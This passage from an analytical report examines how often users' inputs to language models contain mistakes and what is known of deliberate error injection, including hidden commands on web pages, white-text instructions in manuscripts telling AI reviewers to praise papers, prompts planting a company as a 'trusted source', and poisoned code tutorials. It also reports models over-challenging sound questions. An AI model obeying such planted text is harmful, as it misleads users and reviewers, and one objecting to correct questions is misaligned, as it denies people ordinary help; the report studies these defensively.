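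With a sample of only 30 conversations, the share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 per cent, assuming the conversations were drawn at random. The researchers also didn't assign some people to give complete information and others incomplete, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the loss the omissions caused. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to the model in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

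Most of the loss came after the models had given good advice, because participants often left out relevant conditions that a model had named. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0 per cent of these were correct, so participants had to choose from mostly wrong suggestions.

A press summary from Nature Asia (2026) says that participants often gave the models "incomplete or incorrect information", but the paper counts only incomplete information. The difference matters because an omission and a false statement need different remedies. Suppose the student with the baker's problem forgets to mention that the baker sold 70 rolls. The model will correctly calculate that 8 × 15 = 120 and answer that 120 rolls are left. The text contains no error for the model to find, so it could only ask whether she has left something out.

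The trial may understate how often real patients get facts wrong, because participants had an accurate description in front of them. Real patients have to rely on memory and may be frightened or in pain. But they also know how the symptoms feel and have more reason to mention all of them.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the human participants, and their results did not indicate which medical problems real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that use a model to write "human" mistakes, as Feng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did, because the model's mistakes may be quite different from the ones people make.

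### What the counts can support

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because the studies used different units and different definitions of a mistake. Yu and colleagues counted questions, Eltigani and colleagues counted messages, and O'Brien and colleagues counted conversations. The conversations about Python averaged about 3.5 user messages. If each of the 450 conversations with a mistake was that long and had only one mistaken message, the rate would fall from 3.9 per cent of conversations to 1.1 per cent of messages. The definitions differ even more than the units, since they cover mistakes as different as a misspelled word, a false belief about physics and a missing symptom.

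It is more reasonable to give each kind of mistake its own range.

| Kind of mistake | Range | Where the range comes from | Selected for likely errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Under 5 to 26 per cent of questions | Web searches and a Reddit forum, up to 2019 | No, but filtering affected the rates |
| Spelling error | About 6 to 12 per cent of typed queries | One WhatsApp chatbot with 96 users | No |
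| False belief about what the chatbot can do | About 4 to 10 per cent of conversations | Python conversations in 2023 and 2024 | The 754 reviewed conversations were, but the random sample of 500 was not |
| Missing information | About 8 per cent of queries to half of first messages | The WhatsApp chatbot and the medical trial | No |
| Wrong equation or faulty working | Unknown | No count found | |

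The range for spelling allows for chance in a sample of 360 queries but not for how few people wrote them, so the real uncertainty is greater. The range for false premises probably overstates the rate across all chatbot use, where 2 to 5 per cent is a better guess. The ranges should be applied to another group of users only if there is good reason to think those users behave similarly.

Even the low figures imply many mistakes. If the rate were 2 per cent, a service that answers a million queries a day would receive 20,000 with a false premise. Honest mistakes therefore probably far outnumber deliberate attempts to plant a false statement, as Feng and colleagues assume. But this conclusion depends on the scale of ordinary use and on a guess that attacks are rare, and it would be wrong for a service whose operator altered every question.

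### From a mistake to a harmful decision

Evidence about what people do with a wrong answer comes from separate studies, mostly of errors that the models made themselves. The counts of real mistakes and the experiments with planted errors don't cover it.

In the WhatsApp study, about 32 of the chatbot's 360 answers (9 per cent) were inaccurate or out of date in a way that users couldn't easily recognise. Users left nearly two thirds of these unchallenged, even though the researchers counted any correction, rewording or request for a new answer as a challenge. Most of the unchallenged answers came well after users had got to know the service, so early experimentation doesn't explain them. But a user who says nothing may have ignored the answer, checked it elsewhere or never needed it.

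An experiment at Microsoft Research provides more direct evidence that people act on wrong answers. Jake Hofman, who also worked on the mathematics study with Kumar, described it in a talk. Participants chose between pairs of cars using either ordinary web search or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. When the tool gave a wrong figure, people mostly failed to notice and often chose the wrong car. Highlighting the figures in which the model had low confidence greatly reduced the problem.

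Bean and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since many of their participants didn't use correct advice. The difference may be due to the task, because a single figure for a car is easy to copy into a decision, while a list of possible illnesses requires judgement. The share of wrong answers that people act on could therefore be high for the student, who wants one number, and much lower for a patient who reads several suggestions and then calls a doctor anyway.

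To measure the whole process, a service could draw conversations at random, mark the false statements in them, check whether each one changed the model's answer, and later ask the users what they did with the answer. No published study appears to have followed real mistakes through all these steps. Until one does, we can say that unintended mistakes are common, but not how much harm they cause.

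## What is known of deliberate attacks outside the laboratory

Only records of real attacks can show how often people try to plant errors and how much harm this does. Most recorded attacks planted a command rather than a false fact or a faulty reasoning step, so they aren't error injection. There are fewer recorded cases of planted false facts, and they are harder to interpret because people who publish falsehoods online may be trying to mislead human readers and affect chatbots only by accident.

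### Commands on live web pages

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, nearly all from a public archive of October 2025, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of planted commands. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials on this kind of attack. The other 15,387, found on 11,722 pages, were commands meant for AI systems. About eight in every million pages in the public archive contained such a command.

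| Purpose of the command | Commands | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some commands had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

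Many of these commands are not attacks in the usual sense, because the site's own operator was responsible for about 80 per cent of them, and most of the disruptive ones are requests for nonsense such as random numbers. The promotional commands are most like the dishonest homework website, because they are meant to change what a user reads. About a third of the promotional commands are instructions to cite a particular source, and all of those are on two websites.

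Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different commands by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, with each page supplied in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models obeyed in 8 per cent of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a command was hidden from human readers. Planted commands did far more damage to DeepSeek R1 in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory experiments. The two studies used different tasks and models, and in the web page test some models failed to summarise long pages at all, which also counted as not obeying. The 1.6 per cent is therefore a reasonable guide to how often the commands now online work, but a poor one to what a determined attacker could achieve.

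Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion. The few commands that aimed to steal data were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

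### Commands that favour the people who planted them

Some companies have put commands behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that includes an order to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant saves the order in the notes it keeps between conversations, the order can affect its later advice. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. The wording leaves little doubt that the companies meant to influence the assistant. Biased recommendations would harm users, but finding the requests doesn't show that anyone bought a worse product because of one.

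Academic authors have done something similar. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts on a preprint website were found to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only a positive review. The manuscripts' authors had used tricks such as white text, so human readers would not see the instructions, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot would pass them on. A biased review could harm the journal and any researchers competing for space in it.

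One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another, a professor at Waseda University quoted by Smithsonian magazine, called the hidden text a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin replies that the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. This is a strong reply, because hidden text can expose lazy reviewers without telling the AI to praise the paper. Some teachers, for example, hide instructions in assignments that make a chatbot include an odd word in its essay, which exposes the student without improving anyone's mark.

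According to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, many of the authors used the hidden text to boast of their study's reliability, originality or importance, not just to give commands. If such a boast is untrue and the model relies on it when judging the paper, the author has planted a false claim as well as a command.

### A disease that doesn't exist

The clearest evidence that a planted false fact can reach users comes from a deliberate test. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and linked it to computer screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the condition as relatively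 rare, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not name the condition.

Cause and intent are unusually easy to establish here. Nobody had written about bixonimania before the team invented it, so the chatbots' answers must have come from the planted texts or from something based on them. The researchers also declared their purpose. The magazine names no patient who came to harm, but some scientists cited the preprints, even though they credited funding to the Galactic Triad and at least one said that the entire paper was made up.

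An invented disease is an easy case for an attacker, however, because there are no correct pages about it to contradict the false ones. Someone who wanted chatbots to give a wrong symptom for measles would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

An academic dispute about Russian propaganda also centres on competition between sources. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate reproduced by the AI Incident Database. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33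 per cent of answers and attributes this to a deliberate strategy, which other researchers call LLM grooming.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) gives a much lower figure. Its researchers entered each of 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim. The researchers think chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, topics with so few good sources that a search turns up bad ones.

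They also say that NewsGuard relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for scoring answers. They add that it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. If so, the 33 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbots misled people.

The 5 per cent rate is uncertain too. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so repeating the prompts added little information. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. A different set of thirteen prompts might have given a very different rate.

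Later tests are also harder to interpret because publicity can fill a data void. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots dismissed the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls the test anecdotal, and it can't show how the chatbots would have answered before fact-checkers wrote about those claims.

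All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions, and none in response to three claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The researchers treat this as evidence against grooming, which they would expect to affect all kinds of questions. But this is weak evidence about intent, because a propagandist who wanted to mislead chatbots would do best with claims nobody has yet corrected. A deliberate campaign that exploits data voids would therefore produce the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody may create a data void artificially. Their results are better evidence about reach, and suggest that people who ask ordinary questions will rarely see the network's claims.

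Evidence of intent has to come from the network's behaviour. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than at individual readers. The group's researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. A network might also publish millions of articles to fill ordinary search results or to impress its funders. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

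Other writers combine the two explanations. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, attributes some chatbot errors to propaganda that had spread widely enough to reach search results, and other errors to direct attempts to corrupt the models. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. This combined view seems the most plausible. If it is right, the network is a real attempt at error injection that has had limited success so far, though nobody has proved that such an attempt was made.

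### Thefts that may or may not have targeted a model

In the best-documented case of lost money, from November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing $2,500 after asking ChatGPT to help write a trading program. According to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the chatbot recommended a fraudulent website that posed as an interface to Solana, a blockchain. The suggested code sent the site the trader's private key, which controls the money in an account, and the account was empty within 30 minutes.

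Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes how thieves promoted the same fake service. To plant the false claim that it was real, they published tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, and used several fake accounts to make the work look genuine. SC Media reports that at least five victims included the malicious code in their own work, and that some of them seemed to be programming with AI help.

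They clearly intended to steal. heise online's *ChatGPT* explains that people should never hand over a private key. It is less certain that they intended to mislead a model. Netcraft, a security firm, describes the campaign as an effort to poison AI coding assistants, but thieves would publish the same tutorials and forum answers to reach human programmers. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT learned of the service in training or found it through a search. The case shows that a planted falsehood can reach a user through a chatbot and cost them money, though the amount comes from the victim's own report.

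A similar doubt applies to a fraud from 2026. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fake online shops posing as Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The company had gone into administration in January, and no official website remained after Next absorbed it. Customers were still searching for one, so the fraudsters had good reason to build fake shops even if no chatbot read them. The missing site also left a data void much like those in the Pravda dispute.

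Text written specifically for models would be stronger evidence that attackers were targeting them. An article reposted on longform.social describes malicious software packages and says investigators believe the attackers wrote the documentation to persuade coding assistants to recommend the packages. This would be error injection in the full sense, but a repost is weak evidence.

The same article describes an accident that could have become an attack. A model invented the name of a software package, and the name appeared in 237 code repositories. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered it. If an attacker had registered it instead, they could have delivered malicious code to anyone who tried to install the package, without planting anything for a model to read.

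### Planted reasoning steps

A limited search found no confirmed case of a planted reasoning step causing a loss outside the laboratory. The search did not cover threat reports from OpenAI or Anthropic, so such a case may already have been reported.

Attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods to planting errors in reasoning. A wrong equation works only on a question that uses it, whereas a fake shop can deceive anyone who wants a handbag. Researchers who wanted to mislead an AI reviewer could have put a subtly faulty proof in their manuscripts, but the 18 known cases used hidden instructions instead, as Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about easy methods would predict. However, a faulty proof planted for this purpose would look like an honest mistake, so nobody would have counted it.

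### Why the counts are unreliable

Researchers find planted commands partly because commands have recognisable wording. Khodayari and colleagues began by searching for typical phrases, as did Google. No phrase distinguishes a stock figure that a saboteur changed to 110 from one that a clerk mistyped. Commands therefore predominate in the results partly because of how the researchers searched, and the results provide almost no evidence of how common planted false facts are.

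Victims have the same difficulty. The trader knew something was wrong because the money disappeared within half an hour. A student who gets 40 rolls instead of 50 will probably blame her own arithmetic or the model. Even if she traces the error to a web page, she can't tell whether its author knew the figure was false. The purpose of a planted command is clear from its text, but proving that someone planted a false fact deliberately usually requires a confession, a financial motive or a pattern of behaviour.

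Counts can also become inaccurate when repeated. Microsoft counted more than 50 requests and 31 companies, but the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reported more than 50 companies. The unit counted also matters. In the count by Khodayari and colleagues, a single website accounts for as many as 2,180 commands, so one person's decision can look like thousands of attacks.

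Some publishers of these figures benefit from alarming ones. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, and news sites want readers. AI News (2026) claimed in its report on Google's search that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, although Google had found mostly pranks and experiments and had counted attempts rather than successes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling up with traps, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of eight pages in a million. Google and Microsoft have mixed interests because they sell both security services and the AI products under attack.

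A lack of reports doesn't show that attacks are rare, either. The public archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it can't include private documents, the output of tools, or changes that an intermediary such as the homework website makes to messages between a user and a model. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound even for commands.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. Suppose, as an invented example, that victims recognise one in 100 successful error injections and that one in 20 of those cases becomes public. On average, 2,000 successful attacks would produce one public report. The chance of no report would be 61 per cent after 1,000 successful attacks and about 5 per cent after 6,000.

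## Trials of remedies for both kinds of error

A developer who finds 8 × 15 = 110 in a prompt usually can't tell whether a student miscalculated or a website operator planted the equation. A remedy that worked in both cases would make this matter less. But most trials test remedies on ordinary mistakes, which may not include the errors an attacker would find by searching. Many also don't fully measure how the remedy affects users whose statements were correct.

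### Correcting the error early

Feng and colleagues first measured how much a correction helps when the model is certain to make one. They gave three Llama 3.2 models wrong equations and controlled the first step of the chain of thought, which contained a right correction, a wrong correction or none. The table shows the percentage accuracy on known questions. The last column is calculated from the relative gains they report.

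| Model | No error | Wrong equations | Wrong equations, corrected in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3 | 38.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.4 | 38.3 | 77.2 |

The larger models regained most of the accuracy they had lost, but none recovered completely, perhaps because the wrong equations were still in the prompt. When the correction was wrong or missing, the smallest model's accuracy fell by about a third, to 26 per cent, and that of the other two rose only to about 41 and 49 per cent.

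Accurate corrections helped most when they came in the first tenth of the reasoning. When they came later, the smallest model could do worse than with no correction. For example, if a model has already written 110 − 70 = 40 and a correction then changes the product from 110 to 120, the model has to redo the subtraction, but a small model may continue from the 40.

These experiments show how much a correction helps, but the experimenters supplied the right equation. To get a model to find the equation itself, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on 1,054 examples that each began with an accurate correction. The examples were all separate from the test questions.

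| GPT-4o-mini | No error | Wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.03 | 85.64 |
| With an instruction to correct errors | 96.13 | 88.21 |
| Fine-tuned | 95.31 | 95.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with the instruction | 95.71 | 95.68 |

Feng and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone produced the 95.68 per cent, but their table shows that the model also needed the instruction to reach that figure. The difference is too small to matter much. Either way, errors that used to lower the model's score by 12 points now have almost no effect on it.

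The fine-tuned model tried to correct every input that contained errors. With the instruction added, 80.37 per cent of its responses made a factual correction. In the other fifth, the model left an error in place or introduced a new one, though its final answer was usually right. A student could therefore get the right number of rolls but a wrong explanation of her mistake.

Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 2.7 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain wrong equations in practice, which nobody knows. If 5 per cent do, overall accuracy falls from 97.4 to 95.3 per cent, because the loss on the many clean questions outweighs the gain on the few others. Fine-tuning alone raises overall accuracy only if more than about 22 per cent of questions contain wrong equations. The threshold is 19 per cent for fine-tuning with the instruction and 43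 per cent for the instruction alone.

These thresholds are probably too high, because the test used only questions that the original model had answered correctly. A different model of equal ability would miss some of those questions and make up for it on others that the test left out. The thresholds also don't account for the benefit of telling a student about her mistake.

A more serious gap is that every training example contained an error. A model trained this way might start objecting to correct equations, and its accuracy on clean questions wouldn't show how often. The planted errors also imitated human mistakes, so the results don't show that the fine-tuned model would resist an error found by search.

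### Training on faulty working

Fine-tuning on corrections requires somebody to write them, whereas reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and gets a score, can use the final answer alone. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 500 competition problems. In some, the model had to continue from a first step that contained one error. It scored 1 if it still reached the right answer and −1 if it didn't.

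They used a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets an adjusted score:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's score, R̄ is the group's average score, σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive adjusted score more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all attempts fail or all succeed, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

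For the test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a faulty first step for each of 100 new problems. One of these steps gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n* ÷ (*n* − 2) degrees instead of 180(*n* − 2) ÷ *n*. For a square, the faulty formula gives 360 degrees instead of 90.

The model trained on a mixture of clean and faulty working solved 24 per cent of these problems. A model trained the same way but without the faulty steps solved 19 per cent, and the untrained model solved 20 per cent. Both trained models solved 41 per cent of the clean problems. Amjith and colleagues conclude that faulty examples teach a model to recover without reducing its accuracy on clean problems, and that training on clean working alone makes a model easier to mislead.

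Neither conclusion is secure with 100 problems. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four points, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The claim about ordinary training rests on a difference of one problem, between 19 and 20 per cent. Even if the benefit is real, the best model was 17 points less accurate after a faulty first step than on clean problems.

The training also lasted only 150 rounds, with only two attempts per problem. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recovering from an error, two attempts will both fail or both succeed 68 per cent of the time, and in those cases the model learns nothing. A longer run with more attempts per problem might have produced a clearer result.

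### Training against an opponent

A fixed set of faulty steps doesn't get harder as the model improves. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GASP, a method in which one model played both attacker and defender so that the errors would become harder to resist during training.

Each round starts with a problem the model can reliably solve. Li and colleagues used competition problems that it had answered correctly in all four attempts. The model writes a correct solution, and a program cuts it off at the start or after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its length. The attacker rewrites the next passage, about a tenth of the solution, to include a misleading step. The defender then continues from the altered passage. The defender scores 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the attacker gets the opposite score.

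In the baker's problem, the attacker might change 8 × 15 = 120 to 8 × 15 = 110. If the defender answered 50 anyway, the attacker would score 0, and training would make it less likely to repeat that error. Training is in effect a search for damaging errors, although the attacker learns general habits instead of testing many errors on a single question.

At first the defender rarely recovers, so GRPO has few successes to learn from. If the defender has a 1 per cent chance of recovering, a group of eight attempts will contain a success only 8 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore added repair guidance. The model is given both the correct and altered passages and writes a short repair. Training then makes that repair more likely when the model is given only the altered passage.

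They tested the method on the GSM8K word problems, with errors written by GPT-5, which was not used in the training. The figures are accuracy in per cent. The figures for planted errors cover only problems that the model could reliably solve without the errors, so they can be higher than the figures for clean problems.

| Model | Clean problems, before | Clean problems, after | Planted errors, before | Planted errors, after |
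|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 58.7 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 95.6 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 67.9 | 72.4 | 14.3 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 82.9 | 13.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 93.7 | 14.7 | 98.7 |

Most of the gain came from the repair guidance. Without it, the same contest between attacker and defender raised accuracy on planted errors to between 34 and 44 per cent. When GPT-5 wrote the repairs, accuracy reached 53 to 67 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that a model learns faster from a repair it might have written itself, because training has to change the model less to make that repair likely. Training on GPT-5's repairs also lowered the model's accuracy more on an unrelated set of factual questions.

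These gains are by far the largest in any of the trials, but the starting figures are suspiciously low. The open-weight models that von Recum and colleagues tested mostly recovered from wrong steps, whereas every model in this study recovered in less than 15 per cent of cases before training. Qwen3 8B also answered only 22.1 per cent of mildly reworded everyday-knowledge questions correctly, though it could reliably answer the originals. Random typing errors did far less damage to the models that Gan and colleagues tested.

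GPT-5's errors may have been unusually misleading, but that wouldn't explain the result for changed wording. Alternatively, a limit on answer length may have cut the models off before they could recover. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to answer more briefly. This is only a guess, but it would be valuable for other researchers to repeat the test.

The higher accuracy on clean problems is encouraging because it means the remedy doesn't sacrifice ordinary performance. However, part of that gain may come from extra practice at mathematics rather than at resisting errors. Unlike Amjith and colleagues, Li and colleagues don't include a model with the same amount of ordinary training in their main comparison.

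After training, the models were also much better at explaining errors in somebody else's work. When asked to find the first wrong step in a solution and explain what was wrong, Qwen3 8B succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time, up from 18.2 per cent. This matters to the student, who needs to learn that her product is wrong, but the result doesn't show that the models would mention her error without being asked to look for one.

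The models did far worse with their own mistakes. When shown problems they had got wrong, along with their own wrong solutions, they corrected at most 10.7 per cent of these solutions. The training used problems the models could already solve, so the right method was available once they stopped following the error. The training doesn't supply knowledge a model lacks, and users are likely to ask about things the model finds difficult.

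Of these three training methods, GASP comes closest to having been tested on both kinds of error. GPT-5 was a new source of errors, but it didn't keep trying different ones on the trained models until one worked, as a determined attacker would.

### Defending against searched sentences

CatAttack's added sentences are harder to train against because they contain no wrong step to repair. In the first version of their paper, Rajeev and colleagues call for stronger defences but test none. The training methods above target faulty reasoning steps, so they don't provide such a defence.

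A defence that blocks only the three published sentences would be easy to build but nearly useless, because the attacker could run the search again. The important test is whether a defence works on sentences found by a new search against the defended model. Many of the image-classifier defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed looked strong until other researchers attacked them in this way.

Such a test would need many questions, because a single sentence has a small effect. The most effective sentence raised DeepSeek R1's error rate from 1.5 to about 3 per cent. Researchers would need about 1,500 questions with the sentence and 1,500 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Rajeev and colleagues used only 225, and running the same questions repeatedly provides less information than adding new ones.

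A filter that removes irrelevant text might catch the financial advice and the fact about cats. It would have more trouble with the suggested answer, which is relevant to the problem and might also come from an honest user. A student who writes that she thinks the answer is about 50 gives useful information even if she is wrong. The filter could also do harm by removing something that only looks irrelevant, such as a remark that a tray of rolls fell on the floor.

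### Checking each claim before answering

Another approach is to check the user's statements before answering. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built DEDUCE, which works in three stages. First, the model splits a question into factual claims, judges whether each is true and looks for contradictions between them. Next, it drafts a plan for the reply, criticises the plan as a reviewer would and settles any disagreement. Finally, it follows the plan by pointing out the error, giving the right information and answering the corrected question. Developers can run these stages through prompts or train a model to carry them out.

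Wang and colleagues tested the system on questions with false premises, contradictions or several errors at once. On their own collection, the trained version raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.2 to 70.6 per cent and that of Gemma 3 12B from 24.2 to 65.0 per cent. The share of cases in which Llama accepted the false claims or ignored them and answered wrongly fell from 57.5 to 10.6 per cent.

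Simpler methods did nearly as well for some models. A few worked examples in the prompt brought Llama to 64.0 per cent, but Gemma to only 36.2 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 69.9 per cent without help, 83.8 per cent with worked examples and 84.6 per cent with DEDUCE.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. On another collection of false-premise questions, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 43.8 to 31.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that fails to detect an error will reason from it, so more reasoning takes it further from the truth.

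Contradictions were easier to handle than plausible false premises. Qwen2.5 7B answered about 75 per cent of sound questions correctly, 45 per cent of those with a contradiction and 15 per cent of those with a false premise. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that coherent false solutions misled models far more often than a single wrong step did. An attacker who knew about a system like DEDUCE would therefore do best to avoid contradictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't study prompts crafted by attackers.

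The extra checking lengthened DeepSeek-V3's average reply from 25 tokens to 101, and GPT-4o-mini's from 28 to 90. A bigger concern is that the paper's three new measures count only questions that contain errors, so they leave out false challenges to sound questions. A model that objected to everything could do well on the measure of how often a model is misled.

### The cost of suspicion

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured false challenges directly, using 120 questions with a false premise and 120 without, all from the Reddit collection that Yu and colleagues labelled. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74 per cent of them, but also 57 per cent of the sound questions. In one case, it wrongly stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is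 not an antibiotic.

The instruction made the model object more often but hardly any better at telling false premises from sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B was even worse at this, challenging 76 per cent of the false premises and 78 per cent of the sound questions.

Wagner then added a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a question has a false premise. The model received the challenge prompt only when the probe flagged the question, which happened for 35 per cent of the questions. Llama then challenged 42 per cent of false premises and 14 per cent of sound questions. When a random 35 per cent of questions got the challenge prompt instead, Llama challenged 26 and 20 per cent, so the benefit came from the probe's selection of questions and not just from using the prompt less often.

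In real use, sound questions would usually far outnumber those with false premises. If 1,000 people each ask a question and 10 per cent of the questions have a false premise, Llama's rates give these results:

| Policy | False premises challenged, out of 100 | Sound questions challenged, out of 900 | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the challenge prompt | 0 | 0 | |
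| Always use it | 74 | 513 | 13% |
| Use it on a random 35 per cent | 26 | 180 | 13% |
| Use it when the probe is suspicious | 42 | 126 | 25% |

If the prompt is always used, users get 587 challenges, of which 513 are false. Users who see that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore challenges, including the 74 that are justified. The probe removes three quarters of the false challenges, but it lets 58 of the 100 false premises through, and three quarters of the remaining challenges are still false.

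Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges. Precision normally means the share of challenges that are justified, and by that definition it only doubles in this example. In the experiment itself, where half of the questions had a false premise, precision rose from 56 to 75 per cent.

The right policy depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Compared with never challenging, the probe catches 42 false premises but makes 126 false challenges, so it is worth using if missing a false premise is more than three times as harmful as making a false challenge. Always challenging catches 32 more false premises than the probe but adds 387 false challenges, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 12 times as harmful. That could be true for a question about drug doses, but it is unlikely for one about how insects survive the winter.

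The share of questions with false premises matters just as much. About half of the challenges made with the probe would be justified if that share were 26 per cent, as Yu and colleagues found on Reddit, but only about 6 per cent would be if it were 2 per cent. The rates are also uncertain. With 120 sound questions, the true rate of false challenges could plausibly be between 9 and 21 per cent, which would give about 80 to 190 false challenges in the example.

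A justified challenge can still give the wrong correction. An automatic check confirmed the corrections in 53 per cent of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. At that rate, always using the challenge prompt would give about 39 users an accurate correction, while 513 others would get an objection to a sound question. The check probably missed some accurate corrections because they were worded differently, so 39 may be too low.

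All the models in this study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger ones may be better at telling false premises from sound ones, and GPT-5.1 corrected nearly all the false claims that Chen and colleagues gave it in isolation. But a high correction rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell the two apart, since Llama's 74 per cent would also look good without the 57 per cent figure.

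The probe might also do worse against an attacker. It missed more than half of the false premises that people had written without trying to deceive it, and an attacker who could see the model's replies could keep rewording a premise until it went unchallenged.

### Checking what a text contains and where it came from

All of these remedies look for signs that a statement is false, regardless of who wrote it. For example, a model that calculates 8 × 15 itself protects the student from both her own mistake and the planted equation from the homework website.

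A source check uses the origin of a text to decide how far to trust it. For example, a system might give less weight to a page from an unknown website than to one from an official statistics office. OpenAI's rule on quoted commands is also a source check, but it doesn't cover facts.

| Origin of the false statement | Checking the content | Checking the source |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own slip | Helps if the model can calculate the product | Doesn't help, because the statement really is hers |
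| An equation added by the homework website | Helps in the same way | Helps only if the model's developer can tell the website's text from the student's |
| A false figure planted on an unknown web page | Helps if the model knows the right figure or can look it up | Helps if the system gives unknown pages less weight |
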